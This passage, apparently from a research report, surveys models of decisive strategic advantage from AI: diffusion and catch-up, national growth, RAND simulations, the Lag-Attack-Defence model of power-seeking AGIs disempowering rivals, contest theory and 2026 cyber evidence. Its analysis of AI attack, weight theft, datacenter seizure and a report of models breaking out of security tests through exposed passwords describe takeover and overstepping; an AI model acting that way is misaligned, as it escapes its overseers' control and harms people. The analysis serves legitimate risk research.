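A shorter lead might still be enough to dominate. A reader objected that the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that a better model would work that way. Another reader argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo accepted this, though he was unsure whether it was enough to offset the shrinking lead. He still thought a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably reach a decisive advantage. Christiano found that plausible for a major nation but not for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to defeat the US government in a war if it could gain control of the government through lobbying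 and activism backed by better technology.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Its speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion from the leader closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, because there is a lot to copy, and then slows down as the gap shrinks. It catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to its own research (δG/a) at the moment the leader stops.

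The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that a follower 4 to 8 months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. For the model to fit those figures, diffusion must provide 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is 4 months, 80 per cent if 6 months, and 58 per cent if 8 months. These percentages are inferred from the model and the proposed catch-up time, not measured from how much followers copy.

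In the same equation, diffusion can limit a lead if the leader advances at a steady speed. The gap then grows only until copying makes up for the difference in research speed, and stays constant after that. If the leader keeps accelerating and the follower's own research does not, the gap has no such limit.

Sharing can also change whether an explosion happens at all. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, gains compound from one development cycle to the next; otherwise they die away. Suppose an improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements in the laboratory that made it, so that laboratory's gains die away if it works alone. If three laboratories share everything and each builds on the improvement in a different way, it leads to 1.8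 further improvements in total, and gains compound across the field. A laboratory that stopped sharing and lost access to the others' work would then fall behind, so AI research could accelerate sharply without any one developer pulling far ahead.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the arithmetic of accelerating growth to national economies. A country with AGI could use its output to make chips and robots, which would serve as extra labour and produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger, although Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

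The essay uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace of growth. A country that starts with eight times another's output reaches its blow-up date, when the equation gives infinite output, in an eighth of the time. Halfway to that date, it has 15 times the other's output, and nine tenths of the way there it has 71 times. If both countries grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at eight.

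The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

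No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, their shares of world output would not change, and an economy that was doubling every few weeks would soon make up the loss. A leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model on American training techniques. They can also train on the outputs of AI services they buy and take apart any robot or phone they can get. AI labour is worth most when it has factories, raw materials and human workers to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell advice to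 German factories, for example, and the new robots would be built in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its companies from making these sales. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by an American-led bloc against authoritarian countries, or by a small group that had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less diffusion, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. This would prevent leaks through people, but a rival could still steal the model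 weights.

The members of a bloc that tried this would also have reason to fear each other. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

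Even a country that succeeded would eventually lose its lead if technology reached its limits and the others caught up. It could make the lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep an enormous advantage even after its rivals had matched its technology.

Forethought considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world's stock is about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that figure in nine months. With the one-year doubling time that Forethought originally estimated for the period just after AGI, it would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's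 capital did not grow. In a later note, Forethought called the company's success more plausible, because the AI available after a software explosion might build factories and robots much faster. A government would have months or years to intervene.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND model mentioned earlier, adds two ways a lead can reinforce itself besides accelerating growth: experience gained from using AI widely, and income reinvested in hardware. A decisive economic advantage is a state in which such feedback widens the gap faster than the follower can close it.

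Sytsma compares a leading and a following economy and measures the gaps between them in natural logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold gap and 4.6 a hundredfold gap. The gaps are x in technology, z in deployment (how widely each economy puts AI to work), h in hardware and y in income. A dash marks the rate of change per year.

- Technology: x′ = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: z′ = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
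- Hardware: h′ = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary advantage and then fade, after which the other terms determine the outcome.

The three λ terms describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 halves the technology gap (in logarithms) about every five years. If λ₁ is positive, the gap adds to its own growth because better AI helps to build better AI. A value of zero corresponds to two economies growing exponentially at the same rate, so that their ratio stays constant.

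The remaining terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it more widely (β). This effect depends on the smaller of z and h, because only systems that have hardware to run on count. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ). If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, τ holds deployment back. Higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines: y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z), where κ is the gap in capital. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z. Sytsma then distinguishes four cases by whether hardware is scarce and whether investment responds quickly.

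| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | Case 1: the gap widens if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Case 2: the gap widens if income buys enough hardware to sustain the lead |
| **Slow investment** | Case 3: same condition as case 1, but income diverges later | Case 4: income, hardware, technology and capital can all reinforce one another with a delay |

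In case 1 the gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. The second condition can fail even when both λ terms are negative. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, for example, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09, even though the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology. Sytsma uses the term "flywheel" for this loop, in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use.

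In case 2, the lead grows if βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). It can also grow if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ is positive. With λ₁ = λ₃ = −0.2 and μ = 0.05, λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.03. If β is 0.5, βμ is 0.025 and the lead fades. If β is 0.9, βμ is 0.045 and the lead grows. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it also protects a leader rich enough to build more than its rival.

Slow investment does not change the condition in case 3, because capital only follows technology and deployment. Case 4 requires several conditions to hold at once, including the inequality from case 2. In cases 3 and 4, slow investment gives the follower more time but does not remove the cause of the divergence.

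### The simulations

To find out how often leads grow, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with fast and slow investment. Sytsma drew the parameters for each run uniformly at random, with λ₁ between −0.30 and 0.50, β and ρ between 0 and 1, and μ between 0.003 and 0.1. λ₂ and λ₃ were always negative.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
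|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About 20 per cent of the runs converge, whatever the head start. A longer head start mainly makes the divergence more extreme, and the share of runs that reach a hundredfold income gap ranges from 39 to 62 per cent. To reach that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the middle column's runs, the leader is hardly dominant, with an income after 20 years that is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

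Of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent have a positive λ₁, meaning that advances in technology speed up further advances. These runs take about 10 years on average to reach that gap. Another 4 per cent reach it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and take longer. Only two runs reach it through the deployment flywheel alone, because a shortage of hardware usually limits how far deployment can grow.

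Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and research, while "ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI.

| Intervention | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, λ₁ positive | Hundredfold gap avoided, λ₁ negative |
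|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When λ₁ is positive, even strong denial delays the hundredfold gaps that still occur by only 1.3 years on average, compared with 6.9 years when λ₁ is not positive. If the follower acts much earlier, strong denial prevents about a quarter of these gaps. The figures for negative λ₁ come from only about 80 runs.

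### How much the results depend on the inputs

The shares in these tables are not probabilities, because they depend on the range that Sytsma chose for λ₁. That range is 0.80 wide and 0.50 of it lies above zero, so about 62 per cent of runs have self-reinforcing technology. About 78 per cent of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. A reader who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10 per cent chance, and accepts everything else, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time rather than half.

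The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma chose 0 to 1 for both for lack of evidence, but with those ranges their product is usually too large for copying to offset. Even when λ₁ is negative, about 86 per cent of draws meet the flywheel condition. Most runs that converge do so because hardware is scarce.

The fastest rate of copying that Sytsma allows, a λ₁ of −0.30, halves the technology gap in a little over two years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a six-month lead with a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion halves the gap in about five months. Companies can copy a training method faster than a country can modernise its industry, so the two figures need not agree. But if national economies absorbed AI anywhere near as fast as AI companies copy each other, many more of Sytsma's runs would converge.

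Sytsma derived the value at the other end of the range, 0.50, from estimates of how much automation would speed up software research, then assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after copying by the follower. That quarter is a guess, and using an eighth instead would halve λ₁. The calculation gives the speed at which an automated leader would pull away, but the equation multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap. The two speeds match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the equation makes it widen faster than the calculation supports.

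The low success rate of late intervention also follows partly from the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so it can make λ₁ negative only if λ₁ starts below 0.06, which covers 12 per cent of the range from 0 to 0.50. Strong denial works in almost exactly that share of self-reinforcing runs. The result therefore shows that this package is too weak for most of those runs, but not whether a harsher one would work.

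Sytsma also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. Copying might become easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy, and Sytsma notes that this could lead to a very large but finite gap instead of unlimited divergence. The model leaves out random breakthroughs, trade in goods, political reactions and alliances against the leader. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, though Sytsma finds in an appendix that dropping this assumption affects the timing and size of the gap more than whether one can occur. The model also assumes that each economy's AI does what its owners want. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military or political control.

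## Models of attack and defence between AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled a race in which a leader tries to disable its rival before the rival can protect itself. They posted a draft of this Lag-Attack-Defence model for comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and do not appear to have published a final version.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

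The simplest version of the model has two AGI systems that both seek power. A system's "takeoff" begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. After takeoff, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence, and a completed defence stops all later attacks.

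The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- TT, the takeoff time, which is the same for both systems
- LT, the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second
- AT, the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack
- DT, the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence

Suppose one AI project begins its takeoff a time LT before its rival, and each takeoff lasts TT. The leader then needs AT to prepare an attack, and the rival needs DT after its own takeoff to prepare a defence. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the attack comes after TT + AT and the defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time cancels, so a single power results if AT < LT + DT.

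Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation. Their two examples are easiest to read in days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

In the first example, the leader attacks 6 days after its takeoff ends, but the follower's defence would not be ready until day 63. In the second, the defence is ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30. The margin LT + DT − AT in the second example averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of 4.4 days, so there is a 0.3 per cent chance that it is positive and the attack comes before the defence is ready.

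These standard deviations are very small for events that nobody has observed. If the lag in the second example still averaged 15 days but had a standard deviation of 15 days instead of 3, the chance of a single power would rise from 0.3 to about 22 per cent. If the lag averaged 27 days, the chance would be 50 per cent.

The model also works with much rougher beliefs. If an attack takes less time than a defence, or less time than the lag, the attack succeeds whatever the third quantity is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. This person might give a probability of 0.70 to the order lag > attack > defence, 0.20 to lag > defence > attack, and a combined 0.02 to the two orders in which defence takes longest. The attack succeeds in all of these, so the chance of a single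 power is at least 0.92. It could be higher, because even when attack takes the longest of the three, it may take less time than lag and defence together.

The 0.92 follows almost entirely from the assumption that a decisive attack takes days and the lag lasts months. That might be right for breaking into a rival's computers. If disabling a nuclear-armed state would take years of preparation, the same model would give a far lower figure.

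Because takeoff time cancels, the model also implies that the speed and shape of the takeoff make no difference. Bostrom thought they mattered. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start is then superintelligent three months before its rival does most of the work of improving itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their result depends on assuming that only timing determines success. If the chance of success depended on how much more capable the attacker was, the acceleration described in the growth models would matter here too.

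The model also assumes that the follower waits for its own AGI before it starts to defend itself. In practice, it could start earlier, using weaker AI and human engineers. If it starts H days before its takeoff ends, the condition for a single power becomes AT < LT + DT − H. In the first example, with a 60-day head start, the defence would be ready on day 3, before the attack on day 6, if the weaker tools could do the work as quickly as AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws could provide such a head start.

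### Whether the leader would choose to attack

An AGI that could attack might decide against it. In the next version of the model, each system compares the expected values of its options. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the leader, a failed attack is worth F, and leaving its rival alone is worth N. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of attacking is pV + (1 − p)F, so the leader attacks when p is greater than (N − F)/(V − F).

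Suppose the leader values victory (V) at 100 and not attacking (N) at 50. If a failed attack (F) would leave it only slightly worse off than not attacking, at 45, the leader attacks whenever its chance of success is above 9 per cent. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if F is 0, and to 95 per cent if failure would be a disaster and F is −900. A leader that has little to gain from victory is also more cautious. If V is 55 and F is 45, the threshold is 50 per cent rather than 9. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building systems whose goals can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources.

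They expect F to be only a little below N. A failed attacker has wasted resources and might face sanctions or retaliation, but it survives and can still pursue its goals. The follower loses everything if it is attacked without a defence, so it will prepare a defence even if it thinks it has little chance of finishing in time. They conclude that attackers will almost always attack and defenders will almost always defend, unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

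If the leading system openly attacked a rival and failed, the consequences for the leader would probably be substantial. In this model, the attacker tries to disempower its rival permanently, so a rival that survives has strong reason to retaliate. If the rival has nuclear weapons, or is protected by a state that does, it could destroy the leader's datacenters. Other powers would learn that they might be next. If the leader is a company's AI, the company's own government might shut it down. Defenders would also learn which methods the attacker used, so they could block them.

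A covert attack fits the assumption better. Spies routinely break into foreign networks, and those who fail seldom suffer much for it. An attacker that can stop before anyone identifies it can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent. So when failure does the attacker little harm, a model with a single attack understates the danger, unless the target learns from each attempt or completes a defence that stops them all.

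### The follower's attack, uncertainty and more rivals

If the follower can also attack, its attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, because it starts late and the leader can spend the whole lag preparing a defence. In the first example above, AT + LT is 66 days and DT is 3 days, so the attack would fail. The follower also risks being hit while it prepares an attack instead of a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think this option changes little. They also think the leader would still rather attack than defend, since in their view a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That again assumes that a failed attack does the attacker little harm. The model also has each system choose between attacking and defending, whereas a real system with enough chips could do both.

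Uncertainty about who is ahead makes more difference. Suppose one system is six months ahead of the other, but neither knows which. An attack takes two months to prepare and a defence takes three. If the attacker is ahead, it will succeed, because its attack will be ready after two months and the other system's defence only after nine. If it is behind, it will fail, because its attack will be ready after eight months and the other's defence after three. Its chance of success is therefore 50 per cent at best. If it is behind, the leader may also destroy it before its own attack is ready. Uncertainty therefore makes defending more attractive, both because an attack may fail and because a defence removes the risk of being destroyed.

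This conflicts with a common view in political science that wars often start because each side lacks information about the other's strength. The two differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems cannot strike bargains, and better information prevents wars mainly by making bargains easier.

Having more rivals favours defence for similar reasons. To become the only power, an attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92 per cent chance against each, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 72 per cent chance of defeating four rivals and a 47 per cent chance of defeating nine. It also has to divide its resources among them, so each attack takes longer. With more rivals, every system faces more potential attackers, and in the model one completed defence protects it against all of them.

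The outcomes might not be independent, though. If the rivals run the same operating system or rent from the same cloud provider, a single flaw could expose them all. An attacker could also take over its rivals one at a time and use each one's chips to attack the next. The Lag-Attack-Defence model has only one round, so it cannot represent these successive attacks.

### When the winner of one round is stronger in the next

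Economists model fights with a contest success function, a formula that converts the forces on each side into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer (1995) used one to study when rivals can coexist with no authority above them. Each rival in his model divides its effort between using what it has and fighting over resources. A later book version of the essay (Hirshleifer 2009) gives examples that include struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

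In the formula, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its forces to its opponent's, raised to a power m, which Hirshleifer calls the decisiveness parameter. If one side has twice the other's forces, its odds are 1.4 to 1 when m is one half, 2 to 1 when m is 1, and 4 to 1 when m is 2. Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if m is low enough and every competitor's income stays above what it needs to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless state in which nobody holds resources for long.

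A simplified contest shows why m matters so much. Suppose two rivals fight repeatedly, one starting with a 10 per cent lead. In each round they divide all the resources in proportion to their odds of winning, and each rival's share becomes its forces for the next round.

| m | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.003 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 |
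| 1.2 | 1.12 to 1 | 1.18 to 1 | 1.27 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 to 1 | 2.14 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

When m is above 1, any lead eventually becomes overwhelming, though this can take many rounds. At m = 1.2, the ratio takes 20 rounds to reach 39 to 1. When m is below 1, the lead shrinks.

This example assumes that the rivals must fight, that fighting destroys nothing, and that neither side produces anything between rounds. It also leaves out third parties who might help the weaker side, any natural advantage for the defender, and chance. If each round gave everything to one winner, with m at 2, the weaker side would win the first round 45 per cent of the time. One fight would then leave a single power, but the early lead would be a poor predictor of which side that was.

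Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of conflict in Hirshleifer's model, for conflicts between AI systems. It could be high if a slightly better model finds a flaw that gives it access to all of a rival's datacenters at once. It is probably lower if each datacenter has its own defences and an attacker has to breach them separately. Hirshleifer's minimum income, which a contestant needs to survive, could also matter, because a developer that loses half its chips might still run its current model but no longer have enough connected chips to train a competitive successor.

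### What fast copying does for each side

In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, copying saves time for both sides. The attacker can deploy its instances sooner, and the defender can send a repaired version to all its machines sooner. If copying cuts attack time by a and defence time by d, the condition becomes AT − a < LT + DT − d, so equal savings cancel. Neither saving is likely to matter much, because a transfer takes minutes or hours, while the race takes days or weeks, most of it spent finding a way in or closing it.

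The effect on the lag could be far larger. If the follower in the first example steals the leader's weights and has them running a day after the leader's takeoff ends, the lag falls from 60 days to 1. The follower's defence is then ready on day 4, before the attack on day 6. But the follower needs enough chips to run the stolen model and has to steal it almost as soon as it exists.

The model requires an attack to be permanent, and fast copying also makes that harder. A defender can keep offline backups of its weights in many places. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 backups, it has only a 12 per cent chance of finding them all. The defender can restore its system from any surviving backup if it still has chips to run it on.

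The repeated contest depends mainly on who can use captured chips. An army may need months to get a captured factory working again, but an attacker that takes control of a datacenter over the network can load its own model within minutes and use those chips in the next attack. If A has 110,000 chips and B has 100,000, and A takes over 30,000 of B's, A then has 140,000 chips to use and B has 70,000.

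| What happens to the 30,000 chips | A's chips | B's chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puts them to use at once | 140,000 | 70,000 | 2.0 |
| B cuts their power, so nobody can use them | 110,000 | 70,000 | 1.6 |
| B wins back 20,000 and A keeps the rest | 120,000 | 90,000 | 1.3 |

Faster rounds make the stronger side pull away sooner if m is above 1 and the two sides even out sooner if m is below 1, but they do not change which of these happens.

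Fast copying is likely to help the attacker more when a rival's chips are in a few connected datacenters, the attack comes without warning, and the attacker can keep the chips it seizes. Keeping them is difficult from a distance, because whoever controls the building can turn off the power. The attacker would need troops there, or staff who don't realise what has happened. If it has either, it gains chips and the defender loses them, and backups cannot reverse that loss.

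The defender gains more if it has spare chips out of the attacker's reach, for instance in an allied country, and enough warning to move there. Detecting the intruder is likely to take longer than sending the weights. The defender must also fix the flaw that let the attacker in, or the same attack will work again on the restored system. If the attacker altered the backups before anyone noticed, restoring them brings the attacker back.

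Fast copying probably makes a rival harder to eliminate but easier to weaken. A balance in which every rival survives could therefore last even as one of them gains most of the computer chips.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Under the ratio formula, an attacker with 110 units of force against 100 has the same odds as one with 220 against 200. In a 1989 paper, Hirshleifer pointed to an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two forces, which doubles here from 10 to 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) focused on the effect of scale in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and found that in two quite different kinds of conflict, growing investment first helps the attacker and then the defender.

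Garfinkel and Dafoe's first case is an invasion across a border with ten crossing points. Neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at a point, and the attacker loses two units for each unit of defenders it overcomes. With two units in each army, the defender can put only 0.2 units at each point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points, and 1.2 units get through in total. With five units in each army, the defender has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through. They give the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940.

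Their second case is the search for software flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender does not. If there are N flaws and each side finds x of them at random, the attacker ends up with x(N − x)/N usable flaws on average. With ten flaws in total, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the attacker can use | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

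When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which also favours the defender.

The defender may still need to find almost every flaw. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 98 per cent of them, the attacker can still use about 20, and one may be enough. The simple model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. AI can write code much faster than people, so the defender has to find flaws faster than its own programmers and AI systems create them.

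This weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reason for thinking that defence takes longer than attack. They base it on research that found attackers have the advantage when investment in cybersecurity is low. They also note that the advantage may move to the defender as investment grows. Two AGI developers, each with thousands of instances looking for flaws, would be investing far more than anyone does today. If both got past the halfway point, defence would have the advantage, according to the same research. But a leader would get there first. Until its rival caught up, the leader could know of most of the flaws in the rival's systems while the rival knew of few.

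### Evidence from computer security in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any then on the market. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

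Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer than before to fix them. Outside security researchers, who had no access to Mythos, found less to report in the software of firms that did. Researchers who had previously worked only on that software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, so some of the benefit spread to firms without the model.

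The effect on attackers is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures rise to two and a half times their earlier number and exploitation stays level, the share falls by 60 per cent without any attacker having been stopped. The results do show that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks, which was a serious worry. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, and the benefit of that might only appear later.

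Project Glasswing also gave defenders an unusual advantage, since attackers had only weaker models. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a US government test of how well models can exploit software flaws. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best public model at the time, scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. In a contest between AGI developers, the one with the best model could use it to attack as well as defend. Mosk also measured when vendors released fixes, which happens before customers install them.

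A direct test of AI agents against each other gives a less one-sided result. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides are equal, because a sample that small could easily miss a moderate advantage for either.

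Other researchers expect attackers to benefit more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current defensive tools can find flaws but struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. It recommends that defenders train their own hacking agents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports another reason from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't, while a defender's AI seldom gets one. The defender's AI can also shut down the system it protects by mistake, so a person has to approve its actions.

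Chismon's argument applies only partly to AGI developers. They could let their AI act without human approval, as states under attack might feel forced to do. But they would still risk breaking their own systems, a risk an attacker does not share. So far, the predicted wave of attacks has not come. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks.

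Patches also protect only against software flaws. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. According to Martin, most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. A defender that had found every flaw in its code would still be vulnerable to these methods.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that the answer depends partly on who has access to the best models. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that automation often does the most damage before defenders adapt. When easy-to-use hacking tools spread in the 2000s, both attackers and people testing their own systems for weaknesses used them.

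A rival might be unable to adapt if the leader controls the tools it needs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that countries without access to frontier AI could face attackers who have it, and that another state can cut off a country's access by restricting exports. A rival that rents its defences from the leader's country could lose them when it needs them most.

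## Models of alliances and bargains among unequal rivals

Strategy games such as *Civilization* have the kind of feedback that worries people about AI. More land supports more cities, which produce more science and more soldiers, which win more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a good player usually becomes unstoppable. When several people play each other, however, they tend to notice who is winning and combine against that player. The alliances shift for a while and often settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength.

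The same could happen among AGI systems. Suppose a leader holds 30 per cent of the power that counts in a fight, and four rivals hold 20, 20, 15 and 15. The leader can beat any one of them, but it loses to the two strongest together. To stop it, the rivals have to see it growing and organise before it holds more than half of the total. It reaches half when its power has grown 2.3-fold relative to theirs, which gives them almost two and a half years if its relative power doubles every two years, but only about five weeks if it doubles every month.

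A leader may be able to match all its rivals together with less than half of the total strength. Allies seldom fight at their full combined strength, because they have to coordinate and each would rather leave the hardest part to the others. If they manage only 60 per cent of it, a leader with 37.5 per cent of the total can match them.

Alliances also form more easily in games than among real states, because players can talk instantly and care about little except winning. The second- to tenth-strongest states could often outmatch the strongest together, but they rarely all unite against it. AI systems might be more like the players, since they communicate quickly and one could send its best model to its allies within hours. But the model's owner would first have to agree to give the weights away, which could take much longer than the transfer.

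### Balance-of-power theorems

In the 1980s, political scientists built games in which the winners of a war take resources from the losers and so become stronger. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, distinguish a system in which no country is at risk of being eliminated from one in which no country is at risk of losing resources. They derive exact conditions for each, assuming that leaders anticipate the later contests an alliance or a war would bring about.

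*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) notes that in a 1990 version of its model, stability requires one country to hold exactly half of all resources. Suppose three countries hold 40, 35 and 25, and every country takes a side in every conflict. The two largest could divide up the smallest. The smallest can prevent this by giving 10 to the largest, which makes the shares 50, 35 and 15. The other two together can now match the largest but not defeat it. Neither will help the largest rob the other, because any gain would take the largest above half, and it could then take everything. The smallest country therefore keeps its remaining 15.

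This balance fails if the country with half the power grows even slightly faster than the other two, because it will soon be strong enough to defeat them both. The balance also gives very small countries little protection. If four countries hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent of the power, the smallest can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so no other country needs its help.

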